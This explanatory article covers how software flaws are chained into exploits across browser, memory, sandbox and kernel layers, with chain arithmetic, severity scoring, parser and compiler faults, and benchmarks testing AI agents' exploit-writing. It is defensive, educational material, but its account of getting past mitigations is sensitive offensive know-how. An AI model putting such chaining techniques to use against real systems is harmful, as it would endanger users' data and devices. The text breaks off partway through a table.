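# Exploit chaining across software layers by AI agents

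## Software layers, flaws and defences

An exploit chain is an attack that combines several software flaws, each of limited use alone, so that exploiting one lets the attacker exploit the next. Attackers need chains because modern systems are built in layers, and each layer limits the damage that a flaw in another can do. A web browser, for example, runs on top of an operating system, contains its own compilers and divides its work among programs with different permissions. Human specialists used to do all the work of getting through these layers, but AI systems can now do part of it. A web page is a useful example to trace because it comes from an untrusted source and passes through nearly every layer before it reaches the screen.

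### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its makers intended. A doorbell that rings twice has a bug, but the bug doesn't let anyone into the house. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a rule the software should enforce, like a front-door latch that can be opened with a plastic card. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern the international catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Under these rules, behaviour can count as a vulnerability if it gives an attacker more access or makes the target less available, but should not if it has no security impact.

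An exploit is an input or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to achieve a chosen effect. If the vulnerability is a faulty door latch, the exploit is a card cut to the right shape to open it. A vulnerability can exist for years without anyone creating an exploit for it. A mitigation is a defence that makes a flaw harder to exploit without fixing it, like a steel plate over the gap between the door and its frame. Under the CVE Program's rules, a way around a mitigation does not normally count as a vulnerability in its own right, because such defences are inherently imperfect.

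A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, though usage varies a little. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts any flaw that someone exploited maliciously before a patch was public, including flaws that the maker knew about but had not yet fixed. An n-day is a flaw that has already been disclosed or fixed but remains on some machines. N-days get less attention than zero-days, yet they make up over 80% of the exploited flaws on a list kept by the security company Flashpoint, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*.

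An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, using the result of each action to choose the next. If you ask for a train ticket, a plain chatbot explains how to book one, while an agent looks up the timetable, finds the 9:15 full and books the 9:45. The loop matters in security work because first attempts usually fail. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a vulnerable program and an input that triggers its flaw, let them make repeated attempts against a test machine, and asked for a working exploit.

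### Reading the page

When a program starts, the operating system creates a process, which is the running program together with its own private memory. Chrome uses several processes. Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 1)* describes a browser process, which handles network requests and files, and renderer processes, which handle what appears in tabs.

The renderer receives the page as a string of bytes, and a parser turns it into a tree of headings, paragraphs and images. Kosaka points out in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* that HTML never produces an error message, because the browser repairs mistakes such as two tags closed in the wrong order. These repairs add to the code that untrusted input can reach.

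The defence at this layer is input validation, because none of the bytes can be trusted. Code that decodes an image file, for example, must check that the data fits the declared width and height before using them. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline from the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, is based on the premise that programmers rarely get this entirely right. The risk rises whenever the bytes determine which path the code takes. The rule therefore allows a component at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, a programming language without memory safety (such as C++), and high privilege. With a PNG image, a process with few rights decodes the complicated file and passes a plain grid of pixels to a more powerful process, which can read it with much simpler code. Content that parses correctly can still be harmful, since a well-formed file name may point to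 a folder that the page should not be able to open.

### Running the script

Most pages also contain JavaScript. When the parser reaches a script, it generally waits for the script to run, because the script may rewrite the rest of the document. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* describes the security change at this point as a step from processing untrusted data to executing untrusted code.

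 The same 2025 paper adds that the machinery for running scripts quickly makes matters worse, because it is so complex.

*Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) counts nine separate execution engines inside SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs scripts. A script starts in an interpreter, which carries out its instructions without first translating them into machine code. Parts that run often move to just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which take longer to start but translate those parts into fast machine code while the script runs. The optimising compilers rely on how the script has behaved so far. If a function has only received numbers, the compiler produces code for numbers and puts a test before it to check that the input is a number. If the test fails, execution returns to the interpreter.

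JavaScript also requires a bounds check on every array access, to confirm that the requested position is inside the array. This is the main check that the compiler inserts at this layer. For speed, the compiler omits the check where its analysis shows that the access will always be in bounds. An error in that analysis can produce machine code that reads or writes past the end of the array. The conference talk *The V8 Sandbox* (2026) explains that a single logic error can make a compiler emit unsafe code even if the compiler itself is written in a safer language.

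Apple's Lockdown Mode and Microsoft's Enhanced Security Mode disable just-in-time (JIT) compilation of JavaScript. This slows JavaScript, which runs 3.5 to 7 times faster with JIT compilation in SpiderMonkey, and stops only some exploits. Sharma and colleagues report that 5 of the 12 exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine in 2025 would still have worked with JIT compilation disabled.

### Working in memory

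Machine code accesses memory by numbered address. A process's memory holds data such as text and pictures, but also addresses that control what the program runs next, such as the place to resume when a function finishes. Memory corruption is a read or write outside the memory that a piece of code is allowed to use. A corrupting write is especially dangerous when it can change one of those addresses. Memory corruption flaws made up roughly 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025. Several defences at this layer are designed on the assumption that some of these flaws will always remain.

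A stack canary is a secret value that helps protect a function's return address, the location where the program resumes after the function finishes. The return address and the function's temporary data are stored in an area of memory called the stack, with the canary between them. A write that runs past the end of the data towards the return address overwrites the canary first. Before the function returns, code added by the compiler checks the canary and stops the program if it has changed. This check can't detect writes that land elsewhere and leave the canary unchanged.

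Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can redirect a program does not know where to send it. Operating systems also randomize the location of their kernel at each boot. Anything that reveals an address weakens ASLR, and Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* notes that attackers can sometimes get such information just by timing how long operations take.

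Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks where a program jumps, on the assumption that an attacker has already corrupted its memory. The developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, describe two kinds of check. Indirect calls, which go through a stored address, may land only on marked entry points. Return addresses are protected by a separate, hardware-protected stack or by a signature that the processor verifies. A JIT compiler makes CFI harder because it writes new machine code while the program runs, and corrupted data must not end up in that code. Coverage differs between systems. In a survey of Chrome 148, the security researcher Esage (2026) lists checks on indirect calls in the official Linux build for x64 processors. On Windows, the renderer opts out of the system's ban on newly generated code so that the JIT can work.

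Chrome has one more barrier inside the process, the V8 heap sandbox. Nearly all the memory corruption that attackers achieve through V8 begins in the heap, where the engine keeps a script's objects. The sandbox therefore replaces the raw addresses stored there with offsets that cannot point outside a reserved range of memory, and it routes access to anything beyond that range through a protected table. An attacker who controls the whole heap still needs another vulnerability to reach the rest of the process. The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1% or less.

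### The process sandbox and the kernel

The heap sandbox confines corrupted memory, while the process sandbox around the renderer limits what an attacker who has fully taken over the renderer can do to the rest of the computer. Chromium's *Sandbox* documentation tells developers to treat sandboxed code as malicious almost from the moment it starts. On Windows, the renderer has so few rights that it can open almost no existing files. When the page legitimately needs something the renderer can't access, the renderer sends a request to the browser process, which checks it against a policy and either carries it out or refuses it. The sandbox therefore relies heavily on the browser process, and a flaw in how that process handles requests can let an attacker escape the sandbox.

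Browsers also put different sites in different renderers, a measure called site isolation. If a malicious page takes over its renderer, that renderer's memory should contain no secrets from the user's bank. According to Esage, Chrome does this by default on desktops but only partly on Android phones with little memory.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It runs beneath every process and controls memory, files and devices. Programs request access to these through system calls, and the kernel checks each call against the rights of the process that makes it. The kernel also keeps programs out of one another's memory. V8's developers recall that on older systems without this separation, an error in one application could crash the whole machine.

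Chromium's developers rank software by privilege. Firmware and the kernel are at the top, followed by programs that run under a person's account, including Chrome's browser process. Sandboxed renderers are near the bottom. Moving up this ranking without permission is called privilege escalation.

The process sandbox is only as secure as the kernel that enforces it. Chromium's developers say that a bug in Windows may let malicious code bypass the sandbox, and that they have no practical way to block all system calls from sandboxed code. They can reduce the number of calls available to it. On Windows, Chrome blocks renderers from using a large group of windowing and graphics calls, and on Linux it permits only the calls on an approved list.

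### Why a crash is not yet an attack

Flaws often first appear as crashes, but most crashes cannot be exploited, as Chromium's *Severity Guidelines* state. Chromium deliberately stops itself when memory runs out or something else exceptional happens. A common programming error makes a program use an address at or very near zero. Every system that Chrome supports leaves at least the first 32 kilobytes of addresses empty, so the access fails and the process ends. Unused "guard pages" beside the stack likewise stop most programs that overrun it. Many of Chrome's standard data containers now also check that a position is within bounds, so errors that once corrupted memory cause a controlled stop instead.

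A faulty memory access near address zero is more serious when an attacker can influence where it lands. Chromium's developers treat such an access as a security bug if its distance from zero exceeds 32 kilobytes, or if they cannot rule out that an attacker controls that distance. To exploit the bug, the attacker still has to keep the process alive, turn one stray access into a reliable way to read or change chosen memory, and get past the defences described above. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents could go from triggering a flaw to exploiting it. The agents received an input that already triggered the flaw, and succeeded only if they used that flaw to fetch a secret that was out of reach without unauthorised code execution.

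Organisations differ on whether a crash is itself a security problem. The CVE Program counts loss of availability as a security impact, while Chromium's developers treat denial of service as a stability problem. For Firefox, Mozilla counts a page that forces a restart of the browser as a security problem, but not one that safely crashes its own content process. The difference matters little for a browser tab, but a repeatable crash of a hospital's booking server may be all an attacker wants.

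### What full compromise means

On a laptop, an attacker who can run code under the user's account can read the user's files, alter programs and settings, and send data elsewhere without compromising the kernel. Chromium's developers regard such an attacker as having total control of the device. Their guidelines give the highest severity to flaws that allow reading and writing across the system with the user's full privileges, and rate the individual bugs in a chain lower. For instance, an escape from the renderer's sandbox usually rates one level lower because the attacker must already have taken over a renderer to use it.

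Phones are harder to compromise fully. Android isolates each installed app, and this isolation also applies to Chrome's browser process, according to Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design*. An attacker who takes over the entire browser therefore still cannot read a messaging app's private data. Full compromise requires control of the kernel, or of a system service with comparable reach. Charrier and colleagues found that several of the phone chains discovered in 2025 needed three or more vulnerabilities, and this extra boundary helps explain why.

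Servers hold many people's data at once, so an attacker may do damage by crossing from one customer's data to another's. Cloudflare runs programs from different customers side by side, and its *Safe in the sandbox* treats one program reading another's memory as the attack to stop. In its example, hardware memory keys catch about 92% of such attempts. In a company's own network, the attacker may instead want a machine's access to everything around it. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, of which 43 affected enterprise products, and about half of those 43 were in security and networking equipment. Most routers and similar devices cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder. Many of the flaws in such equipment also let an attacker send text that the device runs as a command, without any memory corruption. If that command runs with full administrative rights,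 the attacker needs only one flaw rather than a chain.

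## What makes several small flaws one exploit

Each flaw in an exploit chain has a precondition, which is what the attacker needs to use it, and a result, which is what the attacker gains from it. In a working chain, the results of earlier flaws supply the preconditions of later ones, so an attacker who starts out able to send input ends up controlling the system.

Two flaws in Cisco network equipment formed a short exploit chain. CVE-2023-20198 let a person with no login create a local account with high privileges on the device. CVE-2023-20273 let someone with such an account gain root access, meaning full control of the underlying operating system. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust, who discusses the pair in SC Media's *Stop patching by score*, calls the precondition of a flaw its "entry state" and the result its "exit state". Here, the high-privilege account was the exit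 state of the first flaw and the entry state of the second.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows all such paths through a system. In one common form, each point is something an attacker might have, such as a login or the ability to write to a process's memory, and each arrow is a flaw that leads from one point to another.

In set notation, let C be the set of things the attacker has, pre(f) what flaw f requires, and post(f) what it adds. The attacker can use f once C contains everything in pre(f), and using it expands C to C ∪ post(f). A chain is a sequence of flaws that satisfies each precondition in turn, ends with the goal in C, and stops working if any flaw is removed. In the Cisco case, C starts as {network access}, grows to {network access, account}, and ends as {network access, account, root}.

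Some steps require two things at once, such as a leaked address and a way to write to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these cases converging chains. According to its *BF Vulnerability State Model*, fixing the bug in any one of the converging chains prevents the failure, while in a simple sequence the bug to fix is the one in the first vulnerability. On an attack graph, removing any link in a path breaks that path, but an attacker who can meet the remaining flaws' preconditions by another route can still use them. To protect the system, defenders have to break every path to the goal.

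This notation assumes that attackers never lose what they have gained, but a failed write to memory can crash the process and wipe out everything the attacker had set up inside it. The graph also depends on knowing the result of each flaw, which is hard to predict when the flaw corrupts memory.

### Exploits as programs

A theory of exploitation from hacker research explains why the results are hard to predict. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) argues that an exploit is a program for an unintended computer, or "weird machine", hidden inside the target. Early exploits for memory corruption brought their own machine code. In 1997 a hacker showed that an exploit could instead reuse code already in the target, and by 2000 others were combining several such pieces. The attacker's input selected the pieces and supplied their data, much as a program selects a processor's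 instructions.

Bratus and colleagues divide exploit construction into three steps: finding ways for input to disturb the target's internal state, turning those disturbances into separate primitives, and combining the primitives into a program. A primitive is an ability the attacker can reuse to build larger effects. One of their examples comes from an old memory allocator, the code that hands out and reclaims memory for an application. The allocator kept its records next to the application's data, so a write past the end of the data could alter them. Its routine clean-up then wrote a value the attacker chose to an address the attacker chose. The attacker's program runs on an unintended computer that includes every layer of the system, from the application down to the hardware, and any unplanned interactions between layers.

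The security researcher Thomas Dullien formally defined this idea in his 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He starts with the machine the developers intended, which moves between a limited set of meaningful states. The real program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can hold many combinations of values, including many that the design never uses. Some combinations match an intended state, others are brief, harmless steps between two intended states, and Dullien calls the rest weird states.

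In these terms, a vulnerability is a way into a weird state, where the program keeps running but applies operations meant for valid data to data that makes no sense. The attacker's further inputs decide which operations run. Dullien (2011) noted that most of these operations end in a crash. Exploitation means choosing a good starting point, entering a weird state and then sending inputs that make the program break one of its security properties, which are rules that always hold for the intended machine.

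Dullien tests the definitions on a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. The server is secure if nobody can obtain a secret with better odds than by guessing a 32-bit password. He writes one version with a plain array and another with linked lists, in which each entry holds the address of the next. The hypothetical attacker may pause the program at any moment and flip one chosen bit of memory outside a few protected cells. In the linked-list version, a single flip makes the program misread where an entry begins, and the attacker can then extract another user's secret with ordinary requests. Dullien proves that the flip gives no significant advantage against the array version, because an attacker who can't flip bits could achieve the same with at most 10,000 extra messages, which is very few compared with more than four billion possible passwords.

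Under this definition, exploitability therefore depends on the whole program as well as on the flaw. The same flipped bit reveals a secret in one version of the server and achieves almost nothing in the other, so an arrow on an attack graph may be correct for one build and wrong for the next. Exploitation also doesn't require hijacking the program's path. Both versions have perfect control-flow integrity (the defence that checks where a program jumps), yet one still leaks the secret.

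Applying the definition to real software is much harder. Developers rarely write down a full description of the machine they intend, so it is often unclear which states are weird or which security properties apply. The number of weird states is also unknown, and proving that a flaw is harmless means showing that no sequence of inputs breaks a security property from any weird state the flaw can reach. Dullien lists cases where experts wrongly judged a flaw unexploitable, including one in the Apache web server and random bit flips caused by faulty memory chips. The definition can also miss faulty designs. If the developers intended a password-reset page that lets anyone reset anyone's password, the program can follow the design exactly and never enter a weird state.

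### Borderline cases

Two bugs in one component form a chain if one provides something required to exploit the other, although this chain does not cross layers. For example, one bug might reveal an address and the other might allow a write to it. A single bug can also set off a series of errors, which can make it difficult to tell whether there are two bugs or one. A program might calculate a length wrongly and then copy that many bytes, running past the end of the available space. The copying code works correctly, so only the calculation needs fixing. NIST's *Bugs Framework (BF) Features* describes this as a faulty operation on good data followed by correct operations on bad data. An analyst can count the bugs by counting the faulty operations.

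An attacker may also get around a mitigation without using a second flaw, for example by reusing the program's own code when code on the stack is not allowed to run. Such a step belongs on an attack graph because it has a precondition and a result, but it isn't a flaw, so an exploit with one flaw and one bypass is not a chain. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, treats bypasses similarly. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the non-profit that maintains the system, counts evading address randomization towards the difficulty of exploiting the original flaw. Dullien warns that an attacker may need to do this work only once, since the same technique can be reused against the same target.

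A leaked memory address usually does no harm by itself. It becomes part of a chain when a later step depends on it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counts such leaks as separate steps on a ladder of capabilities. A leak's severity depends on what else the attacker has. FIRST gives the example of a web server that reveals the administrator's password to a stranger. An analyst should count only the loss of confidentiality, because the stranger may have nowhere to enter the password. If the server reveals the password to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, the analyst should count full control, because that person can log out and log back in as the administrator.

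An attack that spreads between machines on a network differs from an exploit chain within one system, although an attack graph can describe both. An intruder who takes over an office computer and finds a saved password for a file server can log in to the server without exploiting any flaw in it. The intruder also keeps access to the office computer if the next step fails, whereas a failed step in a browser chain often ends the attempt. How far the intruder gets depends heavily on unnecessary access rights that have built up over time, which Greene calls "privilege debt". A virtual machine is a borderline case because it behaves like a separate computer but runs as software on a host. An escape from the virtual machine to its host can be part of a cross-layer chain, since both run on the same physical machine.

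### How the number of chains grows

A modest increase in the number of known flaws can greatly increase the number of working exploit chains. Suppose a system has four layers with 5 known flaws in each, and a chain needs one flaw from every layer. There are 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences, each with three joins where the result of one flaw must meet the precondition of the next. If neighbouring flaws fit together one time in ten, each sequence has a one in a thousand chance of working, so the expected number of working chains is 0.625. Doubling the flaws to 10 per layer gives 10,000 sequences and 10 expected working chains, sixteen times as many. In general, n flaws in each of k layers, with a probability p that neighbours fit, give an expected nᵏ × pᵏ⁻¹ working chains.

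An attacker who can test each join separately doesn't need to try every sequence from start to finish. Doubling the flaws per layer from 5 to 10 raises the number of tests from 75 to 300, a fourfold increase, while the expected number of chains rises sixteenfold. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Didn't Break Vulnerability Management*, an opinion article, argues that AI tools make this kind of testing easy, where it once took considerable skill and time.

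The calculation assumes that the three joins in a sequence are independent, so a good fit at one join doesn't change the odds at the others. But real flaws differ greatly in how useful they are. One that lets the attacker write anywhere in memory may fit almost any flaw in the next layer, while one that changes a single fixed byte may fit none. Suppose instead that one flaw in ten fits everything in the next layer and the other nine fit nothing. The expected number of chains stays the same, but the chance of having any chain falls sharply, because the working chains are concentrated in a few systems.

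| | 5 flaws per layer | 10 flaws per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sequences | 625 | 10,000 |
| Joins to test | 75 | 300 |
| Expected working chains | 0.625 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one chain, independent joins | 32% | 97% |
| Chance of at least one chain, one flaw in ten fits everything | 7% | 28% |

Real systems differ from the model in other ways too. All the flaws must be present in the same version, which patches make less likely. Some chains skip a layer, and others need two flaws in one layer. Defences in different layers can also fail for the same reason, so an attacker who gets past one is more likely to get past another. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and a skilled attacker may combine flaws that a less skilled one would discard.

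### Severity scores and chains

FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual vulnerabilities. An analyst scores each one on how an attacker can reach it, what privileges the attacker needs, whether a user has to do something, and how much damage can follow.

Adding the CVSS scores of several flaws is meaningless because the scale comes from a ranking. Two flaws that each score 5, for example, don't add up to a 10. To create version 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts which groups were more severe. It ranked the groups with the Elo method, which is also used to rank chess players, and then fitted the ranking to the 101 available scores from 0.0 to 10.0.

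Earlier CVSS guidance was to ignore interactions between vulnerabilities, according to LevelBlue's *CVSS for Penetration Test Results (Part II)*. Under the version 4.0 guidance, analysts can publish a combined score for a chain if they also list each flaw and its score. In FIRST's example, a remote flaw lets an outsider run code, with limited effects, if a user interacts with the attack. A local flaw gives full control but requires an ordinary account. Running code through the remote flaw provides the access the local flaw requires, so the analyst scores the chain by combining the remote flaw's ease of exploitation with the local flaw's damage.

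FIRST's general rule is to take the least restrictive conditions and the most serious impact. Applied to each condition separately, this rule would drop the user interaction requirement, because the local flaw doesn't have one. FIRST's example keeps the requirement, which makes sense because the attack can't begin without user interaction. A weakness of the example's method is that the combined score takes its exploitation conditions from the remote flaw, so it wouldn't reflect a local flaw that was very difficult to exploit.

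An analyst also has to know that the flaws fit together. The Cisco flaw that gave attackers root access scored 7.2. Greene, writing in SC Media, accepts that score as accurate for the flaw alone, but objects that defenders couldn't tell from it that the flaw completed a takeover. He makes the same point about two flaws in PaperCut, one that bypasses the login and one that loads program code unsafely. Together they let an outsider run code on the server, but neither record shows this. Greene proposes that every vulnerability record state, in machine-readable form, the access an attacker needs and the access an attacker gains. Defenders could then build parts of an attack graph automatically. For memory corruption, though, the access gained may remain uncertain until someone has written a working exploit.

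A 2026 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, moves federal agencies away from prioritizing patches by severity alone. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions agencies use to decide what to patch first: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on a list of those known to be exploited, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and whether it gives partial or total control. Each question still concerns a single flaw or machine, so a flaw that gives only partial control may look less urgent even when another flaw could complete the takeover. The list of exploited flaws can correct for this, but only after attackers have used the chain.

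## Faults in parsing and compilation

An attacker who can only send input has to start an exploit chain in the code that reads that input. A fault in a parser can let an unusual file or message put a program into a state its developers did not foresee. A compiler can create a similar vulnerability by removing a check that the programmer wrote, even when the source code looks correct.

### Unusual input that a program accepts

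Many formats state the length of a piece of data before the data itself. A program that relies on the stated length can go wrong when it doesn't match the data. This caused Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. To check that a connection was still alive, one computer could send another a short text and its length, and the other would send the text back. If the stated length was greater than the real one, OpenSSL kept copying past the end of the text and sent back whatever lay next in its memory. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) points out that the protocol's rules never allowed such a message, so OpenSSL should have rejected it.

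A length can also be too big for the space a program sets aside for it. A whole number stored in 16 bits cannot exceed 65,535, and adding one more takes it back to zero. Suppose a program needs 65,546 bytes and stores that number in 16 bits. The stored value is 10, so the program reserves 10 bytes and then copies 65,546 bytes into them. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes a flaw of this kind, known as SigRed, which went unnoticed for 17 years in the Windows software that looks up internet names. A record could follow every rule of the format and still be too long for the 16-bit length.

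Sometimes two parsers read one message differently. Android used one component to check an app's digital signature and another to install the app. In the flaws known as Master Key, the two components read a package's contents differently, so an attacker could make Android verify one set of files and install another. Apple's iOS had at least four parsers for XML, the text format used to list an app's permissions. Three of them treated malformed comments differently, as Ali and colleagues explain. An app could therefore carry a list of permissions that one parser skipped as a comment and another read as genuine. An attacker can begin exploiting either flaw without corrupting memory, and each parser may behave exactly as its developers intended while the system as a whole enters an unforeseen state.

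### Recognising input before using it

LangSec (language-theoretic security) is a school of research that treats every input format as a language. Its main slogan is "Full Recognition Before Processing". Developers first write a grammar, an exact description of every acceptable input. A parser that follows the grammar then reads the whole input and accepts or rejects it before the rest of the program uses the data. Momot and colleagues contrast this with "shotgun parsing", in which programmers scatter checks through the code that uses the data. By the time a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of the bad input.

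Another LangSec principle is that designers should keep formats simple. A parser can recognise a date with a small, fixed amount of memory, but to recognise nested structures, such as brackets inside brackets, it also needs a stack to track what is still open. Momot and colleagues recommend nothing more complex than a deterministic context-free language, which a parser with one stack can read without ever having to choose between two possible next steps. They set this limit because an algorithm can decide whether two grammars of this class describe the same inputs. No algorithm can do this for all context-free grammars, so with more complex formats there is no general way to prove that two parsers agree.

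To estimate how much the method could prevent, Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016 and judged that 35 would not have occurred if the library's design had avoided seven bad habits in handling input. They attributed 13 of the 35 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input instead of rejecting it. The other 12 of the 47 mostly involved cryptography or the timing of parallel tasks. These are judgements in hindsight by supporters of the method, who did not rebuild the library to test them. But even a much lower figure would be notable for a library whose main purpose is cryptography.

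### Formats that resist full recognition

Full recognition does not help when the input is valid and the rest of the program mishandles it. In 2020 a correctly formatted photograph made some Android phones restart endlessly when their owners used it as wallpaper. The colour values of one pixel caused an overflow when the phone calculated that pixel's brightness. The phone restarted, loaded the wallpaper and failed again. SigRed also involved valid input. Ali and colleagues say that developers should either narrow the grammar to what the code can handle or improve the code to handle the whole grammar. Both options require developers to know which inputs the code handles safely, and Ali and colleagues accept that developers need better tools to find out.

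A PDF file can have a valid structure and still mislead its reader. The format lets people add changes to a document after someone has signed it. In the Shadow attacks of 2020, an attacker prepared a document, obtained a signature and then changed the displayed content, while the signature still appeared valid. If a viewer refused every document changed after signing, people could not fill in approved forms, which is a normal use of the feature.

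Large formats also differ in practice from their written rules. *RL-GRIT* (2021), which uses machine learning to infer grammars from example files, concludes that such files alone cannot yield a correct grammar for a format of practical complexity, because they lack information about meaning. The rules for HTML are public, but browsers repair broken pages instead of rejecting them, and a browser that followed LangSec strictly would refuse many pages that people use every day. Momot and colleagues recommend that developers write such exceptions into the grammar. They blame automatic repair for making PDF and Flash the leading targets of their time, since a third party checking a file cannot tell a harmless error from a malicious one.

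LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* states that recognising all valid input may be undecidable for some complex formats, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. LangSec researchers therefore recommend designing simpler formats, which is more useful advice for new protocols than for existing formats such as PDF. *CBCL* (2026), for example, is a language for messages between AI agents that was designed on LangSec principles and limits the resources any message can consume. Adoption elsewhere has been slow. Ali and colleagues, who date the idea to 2013, knew of little use by developers in 2021 and of no study of whether the available tools were easy to use.

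### Checks that disappear during compilation

A compiled parser can lack a check that its source code contains. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang et al., 2013) describes an example in FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video library. FFmpeg's code read a length from a file and tested whether adding it to the current position would wrap around to a lower address. The compilers gcc and clang replaced this with a test of whether the length was negative. An oversized length could then pass, and the program would read past the end of its data.

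The compilers were following the rules of C, the language the library was written in. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, including reading through a null pointer and exceeding the largest value of a signed integer. Because of this undefined behaviour, compilers don't have to add a check to every such operation, and C can run efficiently on processors that handle these cases differently. But the standard also places no requirements on a program that performs one of these operations, so a compiler may optimise the program as if that never happens.

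Wang and colleagues state the rule precisely. Let P be a program and P′ a version that the compiler has rewritten. The rewriting is legal if, for every input, one of these conditions holds:

- P and P′ give the same result without undefined behaviour.
- P has undefined behaviour on that input, in which case P′ may do anything.

CVE-2009-1897 was a flaw in the Linux kernel's TUN driver, which lets ordinary programs send and receive network traffic as if they were a network card. One function used a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, that could be null, meaning that it held address zero and referred to no object. The function read a value through the pointer before checking whether it was null.

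If the pointer is null, the early read is already undefined behaviour, so the rule permits any result. The check has no effect on other pointers. The rule therefore allows the compiler to remove the check in both cases, and gcc removed it as redundant.

Normally the early read would still have stopped an attack, because the kernel prevents programs from placing memory at the lowest addresses and ends a process that causes a read there. Linux had a setting to enforce this restriction, but some systems left ways around it. If an attacker could place memory at address zero, the read succeeded. With the check missing, the function then continued and wrote to an address based on the null pointer. According to NIST's *CVE-2009-1897 Detail*, local users could gain elevated privileges on kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1, unless the kernel's builders had used a compiler option that keeps such checks.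 The attack required both the driver flaw and a way around the memory setting.

The source code mistakenly read the pointer before checking whether it was null. Wang and colleagues argue that this mistake would have been mild if the compiler had kept the check, because either the early read would have ended the process or the check would have caught the null pointer. A fix for a different bug had introduced the flaw. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2009-1897*, the only Red Hat kernel with that fix was in a test version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5.4, and the final release was not vulnerable.

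### How much code depends on undefined behaviour

Wang and colleagues call code "unstable" if undefined behaviour is the only reason a compiler may discard or change it. They compare C with an imaginary dialect in which every operation has a fixed result, so that integer overflow, for example, always wraps around. Code is unstable if a compiler could legally rewrite it in a way that C allows but the dialect does not.

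Researchers gave 12 compilers six common safety checks that relied on undefined behaviour, and every compiler removed at least one. A 2001 version of gcc removed one check, and a 2013 version removed five. Most removals happened at the optimisation level that developers normally use for released software, but a few happened at the lowest level.

The tool Stack optimises a program twice, first without taking advantage of undefined behaviour and then taking advantage of it. It reports code that changes only in the second pass, which is called unstable code. Between July 2012 and March 2013, researchers ran Stack on operating systems, databases and other software, and the software's developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs. The researchers also checked the 8,575 packages in one release of Debian that contained C or C++ code, and Stack found unstable code in 3,471 of them, or about 40%.

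That does not mean 40% of the packages were open to attack. The Postgres database produced 68 reports, and its developers fixed 9 after seeing how to crash the server. At least one existing compiler removed a further 29 checks. Wang and colleagues call another 26 "time bombs" because no compiler in their survey removed them but a future one might. The last 4 were unnecessary checks that a compiler could safely remove. But all 11 reports for Kerberos, a login system, were real bugs, and the developers judged that an attacker could exploit one of them remotely.

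### Correct compilation that weakens security

A compiler can remove a check in this way only when the program might perform an undefined operation. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) shows that a compiler can also make a program less secure when it has no undefined behaviour. Suppose a function reads a password, uses it and then overwrites it with zeros to clear it from memory. Because nothing reads the zeros afterwards, an optimisation called dead store elimination removes the write, and the password stays in memory.

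Mathematicians have a sound proof that this optimisation produces a program equivalent to the original, meaning that for every run of one there is a run of the other that gives an observer the same results. The proof therefore depends on what the observer can see. Standard proofs use a simplified machine in which a function's variables disappear when the function returns. On a real machine, the old values remain until something overwrites them. If the observer can see this leftover memory, the two programs are no longer equivalent.

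The leftover password is useful to an attacker only if another flaw lets them read the process's memory, so the optimisation increases what they can gain from that flaw. D'Silva and colleagues connect this with weird machines, the unintended computers that exploits run on. The optimisation restores a part that such a machine could use and that the programmer had deliberately removed.

The paper's other examples concern memory and timing. A compiler may merge a small function into the one that calls it, and a secret meant to be short-lived then shares the longer lifetime of the calling function. A cryptographer may write two branches that take equally long, so that timing doesn't reveal which one ran. If the compiler simplifies only one branch, their running times differ again. The paper sorts such cases into secrets that persist, checks that the compiler removes because of undefined behaviour,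 and leaks through timing. It gives examples of each but does not try to count the cases.

Checking for this kind of damage is harder than checking for correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) prove that an algorithm can efficiently confirm that dead stores were removed correctly, but that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the removal introduced a new leak. To be safe, their approximate method keeps some writes that could have been removed without harm. They also show that several other optimisations are secure whenever they are correct.

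### Compiler-introduced bugs in real software

In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied how compilers introduce bugs in practice. They started with about 10,800 reports from the gcc and clang bug trackers and almost a million changes to the Linux kernel. Filters reduced these to 4,827 candidates, which took about 1,500 hours to examine. They counted a bug only if it was absent when the program ran without optimisation and the compiler had followed the language's rules. They found 122 bugs, grouped them into 48 types, and reproduced 34 of the types.

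| What the optimisation did | Bugs found by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Removed code that mattered for security | 60 |
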